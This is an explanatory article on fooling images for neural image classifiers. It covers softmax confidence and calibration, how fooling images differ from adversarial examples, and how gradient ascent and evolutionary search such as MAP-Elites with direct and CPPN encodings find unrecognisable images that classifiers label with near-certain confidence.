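# Fooling images: using gradient ascent and evolutionary search to probe classifier confidence

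## What is a fooling image, and what does a classifier's confidence mean?

A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise as anything in particular but that an image classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. It may look like television static or a patch of wallpaper, yet the classifier may label it "starfish" or "baseball" with more than 99% confidence. To find such images, researchers start from noise, a blank canvas or a simple pattern and repeatedly alter it to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, called the target class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named these images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and made them for two networks that were standard at the time. Newer designs have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) produced fooling images for ResNet-50, a later convolutional network (one that scans an image with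 small learned filters), and for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

A classifier's label comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the label is right. It behaves roughly like that probability on ordinary photographs, but not on fooling images.

### Images as points

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, those 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Brightening a single pixel moves the point along one axis.

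Research on fooling images often uses the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so each image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet that most of the experiments use, which has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Networks often take these in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

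These spaces are enormous. With 256 possible levels per value, there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> different images of MNIST size, and nearly all of them look like static. A classifier produces an output for every one. Its decision region for a class is the set of inputs it assigns to that class. Together the decision regions fill the space (ties aside), so static has to fall in one of them, and the important question is how confident the classifier is there. The part of a decision region where confidence exceeds a stated threshold is a high-confidence region, and a fooling image is an image that lies in such a region but is unrecognizable to people.

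### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ is the confidence in that class. A classifier with only three classes might produce these numbers for some picture:

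| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of the logit | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Subtracting 20 from every logit gives −18, −19 and −20. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the confidences don't change. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It compares the classes with one another and does not measure how well the best one fits the picture in absolute terms.

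Widening the gaps between the logits does change the result. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give the cat a confidence of 0.993. With only one other class, the top logit has to be 9.2 higher than the other to give 99.99% confidence. With 999 other classes that all have equal logits, as there might be on ImageNet, it has to be 16.1 higher.

Softmax also has no output for "none of these". The three confidences must sum to one whether the picture shows a cat, a teapot or nothing at all. The closest a classifier can get to abstaining is to give each class a third, but this is ambiguous because it should do the same for a blurred picture that could equally well be a cat, a dog or a truck. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, would still prefer a near-uniform output for inputs that belong to no class. They also mention a traditional remedy, an extra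 output for rubbish inputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) proposes a more elaborate remedy, replacing softmax with OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to an unknown class.

Images can also fool models whose scores are computed without softmax, so it is too quick to blame softmax for the whole problem. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The score is a cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, and is computed without comparing rival captions. They started from a white canvas and searched for pixel changes that raised its match with "a photo of a" plus the name of an ImageNet class. The finished canvases, with 0.29% of their values changed on average, had a mean similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same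 classes.

### Confidence on real photographs

If confidence were a trustworthy probability, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 would be right. A classifier that meets this standard at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

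Training with cross-entropy, the usual objective, tends to raise a network's confidence because the loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct class rises further above the others. According to *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), this produces networks whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identifies families of ImageNet models that are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

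Good calibration does not prevent fooling images, though. Calibration is measured as an average over a collection of images, normally photographs from the same source as the training set. A search through a 150,528-dimensional space for one image that fools the network does not sample from that collection, so a network could pass the calibration test perfectly and still assign 0.9999 confidence to a square of static.

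To judge whether a confidence score is high, we need to compare it with the scores real photographs get. Nguyen and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through their ImageNet network, a ready-made copy of the 2012 convolutional network AlexNet. The network's top choice was wrong for 42.6% of them.

| Validation photographs | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| All | 60.3% |
| Correctly classified | 86.7% |
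| Misclassified | 33.7% |

For photographs, then, low confidence is a fair warning of a mistake. A synthetic image classified with 30% confidence is unsurprising, because the network's ordinary errors have similar scores. A synthetic image at 87% scores about as high as a typical photograph that the network classifies correctly, and one at 99.99% scores well above that.

These figures come from one network, and a newer one with different calibration needs its own baseline. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the photographs, because nobody chose them for their scores, while a search keeps the highest-scoring image it finds.

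### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Fooling images arrived a year after a better-known discovery. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an imperceptible change to a correctly classified picture could make a network mislabel it, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Their search begins with a real image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looks for the smallest change *r* that produces the wrong label:

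$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

where *f* is the classifier and *x* + *r* must remain a valid image. With AlexNet they turned assorted photographs into "ostriches". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The meaning of the term has hardly moved since: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that comes from a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

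A search for a fooling image drops both the starting photograph and the limit on the size of the change. It looks for

$$\text{maximise } p_t(x) \quad \text{over all valid images } x$$

where *t* is the target class. Nothing in this formula asks for an unrecognisable image. People supply that half of the definition afterwards, by looking, and it is the softer half. Nguyen and colleagues grant that a viewer who already knows the target class can sometimes pick out features of it; their claim is that a viewer without the hint would not name the class.

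An adversarial example has a correct label that the classifier misses (the picture still shows a lion), whereas every available label is wrong for a fooling image, so a plain softmax classifier can improve only by lowering its confidence. Gupta and colleagues argue in *SPOOF* that fooling is in some respects the more severe failure, because the image rarely contains anything of the class at any stage of the search. That seems fair as a point about how a classifier divides up its input space. It is less clear that fooling does more practical harm, since a person who looks at the input has at least a chance of noticing that it is noise.

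*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes two opposite gaps between people and models. A network can switch labels after a change too small for people to notice, or keep its label after a change so large that people can no longer recognize the image. To produce the second kind, Borji starts with real images and uses a gradient-based search to move each one at least a set distance from the original while keeping the network's label the same. At the largest distance on CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept the original label on 100% of the images, with a confidence of about 1.0. A second network, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, labeled 48.5% correctly, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Expected calibration error on these images was close to zero because the original labels count as correct, so the network's high confidence matched its measured accuracy.

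Before "fooling image" caught on, the term was "rubbish class example". Goodfellow and colleagues use it for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories, and they credit Nguyen and colleagues with making the idea popular again under a new name. The older term describes only the input, which a classifier can handle well by giving all classes similar probabilities, whereas a fooling image must also cause the classifier to make a mistake. There is no agreed confidence threshold for that mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues count any confidence above 0.5 on a rubbish input as an error, while the best-known images from Nguyen and colleagues score above 99%.

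### What a search can show

People may search for fooling images to learn whether confident errors exist, how easily a search finds them, or what they look like. A single example shows that such errors exist, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that they don't, because a longer or better search might find one.

Researchers often measure how easy it is to find a fooling image by counting queries, the number of times the classifier evaluates an image. Ease also depends on access. A white-box search uses the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box search uses only its outputs. A fooling image's appearance is harder to interpret, because it reflects the search method as well as the classifier. A method that tends to draw stripes will tend to find striped fooling images, whether or not the network is especially responsive to stripes.

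Nguyen and colleagues posted their study in December 2014 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015. They tested AlexNet and also LeNet, a small network that misreads fewer than 1% of MNIST digits. They used evolutionary search, which mutates images and keeps those that score higher for a target class, and gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in the direction that raises that score fastest. Both methods produced unrecognisable images that a network classified with 99.99% confidence.

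The researchers "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable", and they had some reason to. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by selecting the ones they like, one of the image encodings in their study had already produced pictures that people could name, and AlexNet's top label for those pictures was often related to the name. Other outcomes had also looked possible. The search might have stalled at low scores. Szegedy and colleagues had needed only a small change to switch an image's label, so the search might also have returned nearly the same picture for every class. On ImageNet, evolution produced a wide variety of images, many with near-certain labels, that people could not identify without seeing the labels.

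## How does gradient ascent find a fooling image?

Gradient ascent is a white-box search, which means it needs the network's weights. It uses them to calculate how each value in the image affects the target class's score. For a network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, one calculation covers all 150,528 values, so the search can adjust them all at once. Measuring the same effects by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 queries.

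### The algorithm

A search for an image of target class *t* goes like this:

1. Choose a starting image $x$, such as random noise, plain grey or the average of the training photographs.
2. Choose an objective $J(x)$, the score to raise. The confidence in class *t* is one option.
3. Run the image through the network and compute $J(x)$.
4. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient $\nabla_x J$, a list of the rates at which $J$ changes with each pixel value.
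5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: $x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x J$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Clip the result, so that any value above or below the valid range goes back to the nearest limit.
7. Stop if the confidence has passed a threshold or the steps have run out. Otherwise return to step 3.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network. It applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. During training, it calculates how the error depends on each weight so that the weights can be adjusted. Here the weights stay fixed, and the calculation continues back to the image to find how the output depends on each pixel.

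The gradient is the right direction for a small step because, near the current image, the objective is almost linear. A small change $\delta$ to the pixels gives

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot \delta$$

Among all changes of the same overall length, the one in the direction of the gradient raises $J$ the most. If instead no single pixel may move by more than a set amount, the best change moves every pixel by exactly that amount, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative, so it uses only the sign of the gradient. In both cases the approximation gets worse with distance, so the search usually takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

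### Which score to climb

A fooling image needs high confidence, so confidence looks like the obvious objective. Two others are common: the logarithm of the confidence, and the target's logit. All three depend on the pixels only through the logits, so the chain rule splits each gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} \nabla_x z_j$$

The choice of objective changes only the first factor, because the second, how each logit responds to the pixels, is a property of the network.

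To find it for the confidence, write $p_t = e^{z_t}/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising $z_t$ increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{S} - \frac{e^{2z_t}}{S^2} = p_t(1-p_t)$$

Raising another class's logit $z_j$ increases only the denominator of the softmax, so the derivative of $p_t$ with respect to $z_j$ is $-p_t p_j$. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so the derivatives of $\log p_t$ are $1 - p_t$ with respect to $z_t$ and $-p_j$ with respect to $z_j$. The logit $z_t$ has derivative 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to every other logit.

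| Objective | Factor on the target's logit | Factor on rival *j*'s logit | Target's factor at *p* = 0.001 | Target's factor at *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $p_t(1-p_t)$ | $-p_t p_j$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithm of confidence | $1-p_t$ | $-p_j$ | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a 1,000-class network's confidence is spread evenly, each class gets 0.001, so that is a realistic starting value. At that value, the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence is 1,000 times as large as the gradient of the confidence itself.

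Suppose, as a toy example, that the image has a single adjustable value, which raises the target's logit one for one and leaves the other classes' logits unchanged, and that the step size is 1. Raising the confidence from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,000 steps if gradient ascent maximizes the confidence, 8 if it maximizes the logarithm of the confidence, and 7 if it maximizes the logit. Going from 0.5 to 0.9999 takes about 10,000 more steps with either the confidence or its logarithm, but only 10 with the logit. Ascent on the confidence is slow near both 0 and 1, while ascent on its logarithm is slow only near 1, where the logarithm saturates.

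Rescaling every gradient to a fixed length makes the slow start less of an obstacle. The gradients of $p_t$ and $\log p_t$ point in the same direction and differ only in length, so after rescaling, the search takes identical steps with either. Rescaling no longer helps when the target's logit is more than about 100 below the highest logit, because 32-bit arithmetic then rounds both the confidence and its gradient to zero. The logarithm still works if it is computed directly from the logits.

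The logit never saturates, but raising it does not always raise the confidence. Take the earlier three-class example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck and a confidence of 0.665 in the cat. A change to the image might lift the cat's logit to 5 but also lift the dog's to 9, perhaps because it added fur. The cat's confidence then falls to 0.018. Confidence can also rise when the logit falls. If the cat's logit drops to 1 while the others drop to −5 and −6, its confidence rises to 0.997.

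### Pictures people could recognise

Gradient ascent on images predates fooling images and was first used to make interpretable pictures. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used it to see what individual units inside a network respond to, and called the method activation maximization. A first-layer unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image of a given norm is a scaled copy of the weights. For deeper units, they started from random pixels, followed the gradient of the unit's total input, and stopped when that input no longer rose by much.

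After every step they rescaled the image to the average size (the square root of the sum of its squared values) of the images in the dataset. Some limit is needed because a weighted sum can grow forever if the pixel values can. They also tried keeping each value between 0 and 1, but the results were worse. They left that constraint out because they wanted to see what activated the unit most, and the image didn't need to be a valid photograph. A fooling image does have to be a valid input, so a search for one must keep the pixel values within the allowed range.

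They ran each search from nine random images to see how much the starting point mattered. Most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar final values. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could easily have many separate peaks. Their networks were small by later standards, though, and were trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of natural images.

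Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the method to the class outputs of an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet. They looked for an image that maximised

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class *c* for image *I*, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. Because the network took in images with the training average already subtracted, their all-zero starting image was really the average photograph. The results had recognisable parts of the class, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often several times over in one picture.

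They chose the logit because a search on the confidence can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores, as in the second cat example. They also tried the confidence and found the pictures less visually prominent. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better-looking images from logits but were unsure why. The softmax function may just be hard to optimise through. They tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to handle, and it seemed no better than the raw probabilities. That counts a little against the softmax explanation, although they judged the images by eye and did not run a controlled test.

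### The 2015 fooling images

Simonyan and colleagues did not report how confident their network was in its class pictures. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues replicated the work on AlexNet with some changes. Most importantly, they used gradient ascent to maximize the softmax confidence itself. They started from the average ImageNet image and added Gaussian noise only to break the symmetry. The noise had a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, about one level in an ordinary image file. They stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%.

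The search succeeded quickly for the 20 classes the researchers displayed, and most of the images were unrecognisable. The slow start and finish in the toy example therefore didn't matter much in practice, presumably because a small coordinated change to so many pixels changes AlexNet's logits a lot. The published images are hard to judge by eye because the researchers subtracted the average image for clarity, so readers see the pattern the search added and not quite the picture the network received.

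They then tried to make the pictures more recognisable by adding regularisation, which steers the search towards simpler or more natural images. The first kind was weight decay. At each step they multiplied the image, with the average subtracted, by 0.99. This has the same effect as the penalty in Simonyan's formula, whose gradient also shrinks every value in proportion to its size. Weight decay favours pixels that the gradient pushes consistently. A pixel that the gradient leaves alone loses half its contrast in 69 steps, while one that it pushes equally hard at every step stops growing when its contrast is about 100 times the size of one push.

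With weight decay, the average confidence was 98.591%. This is lower than 99.99%, as expected when the search no longer maximises confidence alone, but far above the 86.7% median for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly.

A second version used weaker decay (multiplying by 0.999). After every step, the researchers also blurred the image slightly, which removes fine detail, and set the weakest 20% of pixels to zero, which makes the pattern sparser. A third version blurred a little more and took smaller gradient steps. Decay and blurring happen at full strength whatever the step size, so the smaller steps gave them much more influence on the result. Many classes never reached 99% under these settings, though some of the pictures were clearer.

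*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers to produce even clearer pictures, but clearer pictures are less useful as fooling images. An unregularised search tests more directly whether a network can be confident about nonsense. Regularisation is useful for exploring what else the network responds to.

Different draws of the starting noise also led to visibly different final images for the same class, both with plain weight decay and with the heavier blurring. Each image was a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve its combined score for confidence and regularisation in that search. Erhan and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with most starts leading to the same image. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but a class such as "dog" in photographs can look right in many more ways than a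 pen stroke can. A single fooling image is therefore one of many for its class, and its details may depend heavily on noise too faint to see.

### One step from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues cut the search down to a single gradient step. Their method draws an image *x* of Gaussian noise and adds a multiple of the gradient of the confidence in the desired class *i*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \nabla_x p(y = i \mid x)$$

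If the new image does not fool the network, the method discards it and draws new noise. The published examples use the sign version of the step, which changes every pixel by the same amount.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested gradient ascent on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and, for its published examples, counted a confidence of at least 50% as success.

| Target class | Success rate per attempt |
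|---|---|
| Frog | 100% |
| Truck | 100% |
| Airplane (the hardest) | 24.7% |
| Average of all ten classes | 75.3% |

Even for airplanes, success takes about four attempts on average, and ten attempts succeed at least once about 94% of the time. The result for trucks is more striking than the one for frogs. When the researchers gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 samples of plain noise, about half of its confident mistakes were frogs and none were trucks, yet a single gradient step was enough to produce a truck every time. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the network's response staying close to linear even over a large step.

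The success threshold is low, however. With ten classes, if the other nine have equal logits, the target's logit must exceed theirs by only 2.2 for 50% confidence, but by 11.4 for 99.99%. A one-step image that just passes has covered about a fifth of the logit gap needed for 99.99%. The noise is also unbounded, and the recipe has no clipping step, so some values may fall outside the range that a camera or image file can produce.

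Goodfellow and colleagues point out that more classes could make the single-step method less reliable, because a step towards one class is more likely to raise another by accident. The gradient of the target class's confidence includes a term for each rival class, but it is calculated before the step. If every class starts at a confidence of 0.001, each rival's term is tiny, and nothing in the step counters a rival whose confidence rises sharply partway through. An iterative search would correct for that rise at its next gradient calculation. Based on the CIFAR-10 results, Goodfellow and colleagues called evolutionary search overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet.

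### The same search in different coordinates

So far the search has treated each pixel value as a separate variable. Representing the image in another way can produce very different pictures from the same network and objective.

The reason is in the chain rule. Suppose that a list of parameters *y* determines the image through a fixed matrix *A*, so that $x = Ay$, and that the search adjusts *y* instead of the pixels. The gradient with respect to *y* is $A^\top \nabla_x J$. One step in that direction changes the image by

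$$\Delta x = \eta A A^\top \nabla_x J$$

If *A* is the identity, this is ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels. Any other *A* usually changes the step's direction. As long as *A* can still produce every image, the objective peaks at the same images, but the search follows a different path and may reach a different peak.

Olah and colleagues used this to suppress the fine, static-like patterns that pixel ascent tends to produce. They traced part of the problem to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. These layers skip or merge positions, so backpropagating through them leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Changing the step size does not remove the resulting noise.

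Their alternative described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, scaled so that each has equal energy in typical images. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, so this scaling lets the search move further in broad patterns than in fine ones. They ran 2,560 steps, and before each one they shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly at random, which penalises patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly in place. The pictures seemed much better and took shape sooner, but the researchers could not tell whether the wave coordinates led to different peaks or just sped up the climb. Longer pixel searches kept improving, which is consistent with a faster climb, but the wave coordinates also seemed to reduce fine noise even with every other regulariser switched off.

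Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, took a simple version of this idea a long way. They built each image from layers at resolutions from 1×1, a single colour, up to the full 224×224:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\left(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

$P_r$ is a small image of *r* by *r* pixels, and the formula enlarges every $P_r$ to full size and adds them together. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the result is always a valid image without clipping. Gradient ascent adjusts every $P_r$ at the same time.

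A simplified calculation shows how strongly this makes the search favor broad shapes over static. It ignores the tanh and assumes that enlarging a layer copies each value into a square block of pixels. If the gradient is the same at every pixel, the single value in the 1×1 layer collects contributions from all 50,176 pixels, so in one step it changes the brightness of the whole image 50,176 times as much as the finest layer does. If the gradient alternates between positive and negative in a chessboard pattern, the contributions cancel within the blocks of the coarse layers, and nearly all of the change comes from the finest layer.

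Fort and Whitaker used gradient ascent to increase the similarity CLIP measured between an image and a text description, with no target class or softmax. They averaged the gradients from three CLIP models and took 100 steps, each using 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels. The search took seconds on one graphics processor and produced pictures of erupting volcanoes, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags, although nobody had trained the models to generate images. They had to penalize similarity to the text "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise CLIP's score could rise when the image spelled out the description.

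They also tested which parts of the method mattered. Ascent on the pixels alone gave noise-like patterns. Adding the random shifts and noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers too made the picture natural and easy to interpret. The balance of coarse and fine detail in a finished picture also matched that of typical photographs. However, most of the evidence is a set of example pictures, and quality varied between runs and descriptions. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also have no complete theory of why the layers work so well, since the calculation above explains a preference for broad shapes but not why the shapes look like volcanoes.

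Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) later measured how recognisable such images are. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they applied the method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They searched for an image whose internal representation was similar to that of a word such as "Jupiter", then asked GPT-5 to guess what the image showed. When GPT-5 was given the category, it recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons from images based on Gemma's first layer alone. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only the animals. Images from plain pixel ascent tend to exploit the quirks of one model and be hard for another to recognise, so recognition by a second model is decent evidence that the search has found something more general.

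The finest layer in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* has one value for every pixel value, so the method can in principle produce every image that pixel ascent can, including static. Static still scores highly, but the search in layers tends to find other images. Its results therefore don't show that these models respond to real visual content after all and that the static was just an artefact of a clumsy search. Likewise, static from a pixel search doesn't show that a network responds only to static. Both kinds of image reach high scores, and the search coordinates largely determine which kind is found.

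Some ways of parameterizing an image limit which images gradient ascent can find. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes gradient ascent on a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search uses backpropagation through the pixels to adjust the CPPN's weights. Changing one weight alters the whole picture, so large patterns appear before detail. The finished images look a little like paintings made with coloured light, and deeper CPPNs give finer detail. It is almost impossible for a small CPPN to produce static in which each pixel varies independently, even if the classifier would give that image a high score.

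The strongest constraint is a generator, a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), the search adjusts the input to a generator, and the results look almost real. They are also the hardest to interpret because, as Olah and colleagues warn, it may be unclear how much of a convincing dog image came from the classifier and how much from the generator.

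## How does evolutionary search find one without gradients?

Evolutionary search is a black-box method, so anyone who can submit images and read the classifier's confidences can run it. It changes an image at random, runs the result through the classifier, and keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises. It uses these trials in place of the gradient, which gradient ascent uses to calculate how every pixel affects the score before changing the image.

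Evolutionary search takes its terms from biology. The population is the set of images the search currently holds. Each image has a genome, the list of numbers or the small program from which the computer draws it. Mutation randomly changes a copy of a genome, and the image drawn from that copy is the child. Fitness is the score to raise, here the classifier's confidence. Selection determines which images stay in the population and have children, and each round of children is a generation.

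Selection only compares scores, so it doesn't matter how small they are. A child image with a confidence of 0.0011 beats a parent with 0.0010, just as 0.9 beats 0.8. Evolutionary search therefore avoids the slow start of gradient ascent on the confidence. Using the logarithm of the confidence would lead to the same choices, because the logarithm rises with the confidence.

### One champion for every class

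Each run of an ImageNet classifier returns a confidence score for each of 1,000 classes. A search for only a starfish image would use one score and discard the other 999, so Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for every class.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general version of this algorithm. The user chooses a measure of performance and some features, and divides the possible feature values into cells. The algorithm then looks for the best performer in each cell, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. In the search for fooling images, each class has one cell, and performance is the classifier's confidence in that class. The classifier assigns each image a confidence for every class, so an image competes for every cell, unlike a robot, which competes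 only for the cell that matches its height and weight.

The search goes like this:

1. Generate some random images and run them through the classifier. For each class, keep the image with the highest confidence as the champion.
2. Pick one champion at random to be the parent.
3. Mutate a copy of its genome and draw the child.
4. Run the child through the classifier to get its confidence in every class.
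5. Compare the child with each class's champion, and replace the champion wherever the child scores higher.
6. Return to step 2 until the generations run out.

Suppose there are three classes, and the algorithm has picked the champion for class A as the parent. One update might look like this:

| Class | Champion's confidence | Child's confidence | Champion after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | The old one, at 0.40 |
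| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | The old one, at 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | The child, at 0.60 |

The mutation slightly lowered the image's score for A, so a search aimed at A alone would have discarded the child. MAP-Elites keeps it as the new champion for C. Class A keeps its existing champion. MAP-Elites replaces a champion only when a new image scores higher, so no class's best score ever falls.

A child can also replace several champions at once, most easily early on, when most champions have very low scores. The child's confidences sum to one, so it cannot score above 0.5 in two classes. Once every champion has passed 0.5, each child can therefore replace at most one.

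Evolutionary researchers call it a goal switch when the child of one class's champion takes over another class, as in the example. Mouret and Clune suggest that these switches help, and they cite a companion experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than a separate search for each cell. Nguyen and colleagues, however, write that the choice between MAP-Elites and single-target evolution didn't affect their own results, though they don't show the data. Both statements can be true if Nguyen and colleagues mean only that single-target evolution also finds unrecognisable images that the classifier labels with high confidence, not that it reaches the same scores for the same effort.

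### Mutating the pixels directly

A mutation's effect on the image depends on the encoding, the way the genome represents the image. The simplest is a direct encoding, in which the genome is a list of pixel values. For MNIST, that list has 784 brightness values. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues used 256 by 256 pixel images with three values per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), 196,608 in all. Every value starts as a random number between 0 and 255, so the first images are random noise.

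Each value in the child's genome starts with a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. When a value mutates, the algorithm shifts it by a random amount using polynomial mutation, a standard formula that makes small shifts more likely than large ones. In the study, the formula's strength was 15. If that number has its usual meaning, half of the shifts are smaller than about 11 levels on the scale of 0 to 255.

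Multiplying the mutation rate by 196,608 gives the number of values that change in an average child. The study states the schedule but does not do this sum:

| Generation | Mutation rate | Values changed per child, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19,661 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9,830 |
| 5,000 | 0.31% | 614 |
| 10,000 | 0.0098% | 19 |
| 14,000 | 0.00061% | 1.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.00031% | 0.6 |
| 19,000 | 0.000019% | 0.04 |

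Between generations 15,000 and 16,000, about 55% of children would be exact copies of their parents, rising to about 96% in the last 1,000 generations of a 20,000-generation run. A search that strictly follows this schedule has nearly stopped by then, regardless of how good its images are.

A random mutation typically raises the target's logit much less than a gradient step does, as a simplified calculation shows. For a small change, the effect on the logit is roughly the sum of each value's shift times its gradient. Suppose all the gradients are the same size, and so are all the shifts, so that each shift changes the logit by one unit. If all 19,661 shifts in an early child went in the right direction, the logit would rise by 19,661 units. Random shifts are equally likely to go either way, so most cancel out, and the logit typically changes by around √19,661, or 140 units, up or down. About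 half the children would improve on their parents, but typically by less than 1% of what a gradient step could achieve by moving the same pixels by the same amounts.

In this approximation, the gain grows with the square root of the number of values mutated, so mutating more values always gives a larger gain. But the approximation gets worse for larger changes. If an image already scores highly, randomly changing thousands of its pixels will probably damage the pattern more than improve it. Smaller mutations are more likely to help at that stage, which is a good reason to lower the mutation rate over time, though perhaps not this fast.

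### Mutating a program that draws the picture

The study's other encoding is indirect. Its genome is a CPPN, the small network described earlier that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. To draw the image, the computer runs the CPPN once for every pixel. Evolution mutates the CPPN's weights, although gradient ascent can also adjust them by backpropagation.

The nodes of a CPPN can use different mathematical functions, which affect the patterns it tends to produce. The 2015 study used sine, sigmoid, Gaussian and linear functions. A Gaussian of *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so it makes the left and right halves of the image mirror each other. A sine of *y* rises and falls at regular intervals, so it produces a pattern that repeats from top to bottom.

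A toy CPPN with one node of each kind might compute a pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as

$$b(x, y) = \sigma\left(3e^{-(2x)^2} + 2\sin(4\pi y) - 2\right)$$

where *x* and *y* run from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. At two heights in the picture, this gives:

| | *x* = −1 | *x* = −0.5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1 |
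|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| *y* = −0.125 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The sine repeats every 0.5 units of *y*, so the picture has four bright horizontal bands, each brightest in the middle. The whole image depends on five numbers. If a mutation doubles the 4π, the picture has eight thinner bands. If a mutation adds a connection from *x* to the sine node, the bands tilt and the two halves no longer match exactly. A mutation under the direct encoding never changes the whole pattern this way, because each number in that encoding controls one value of one pixel.

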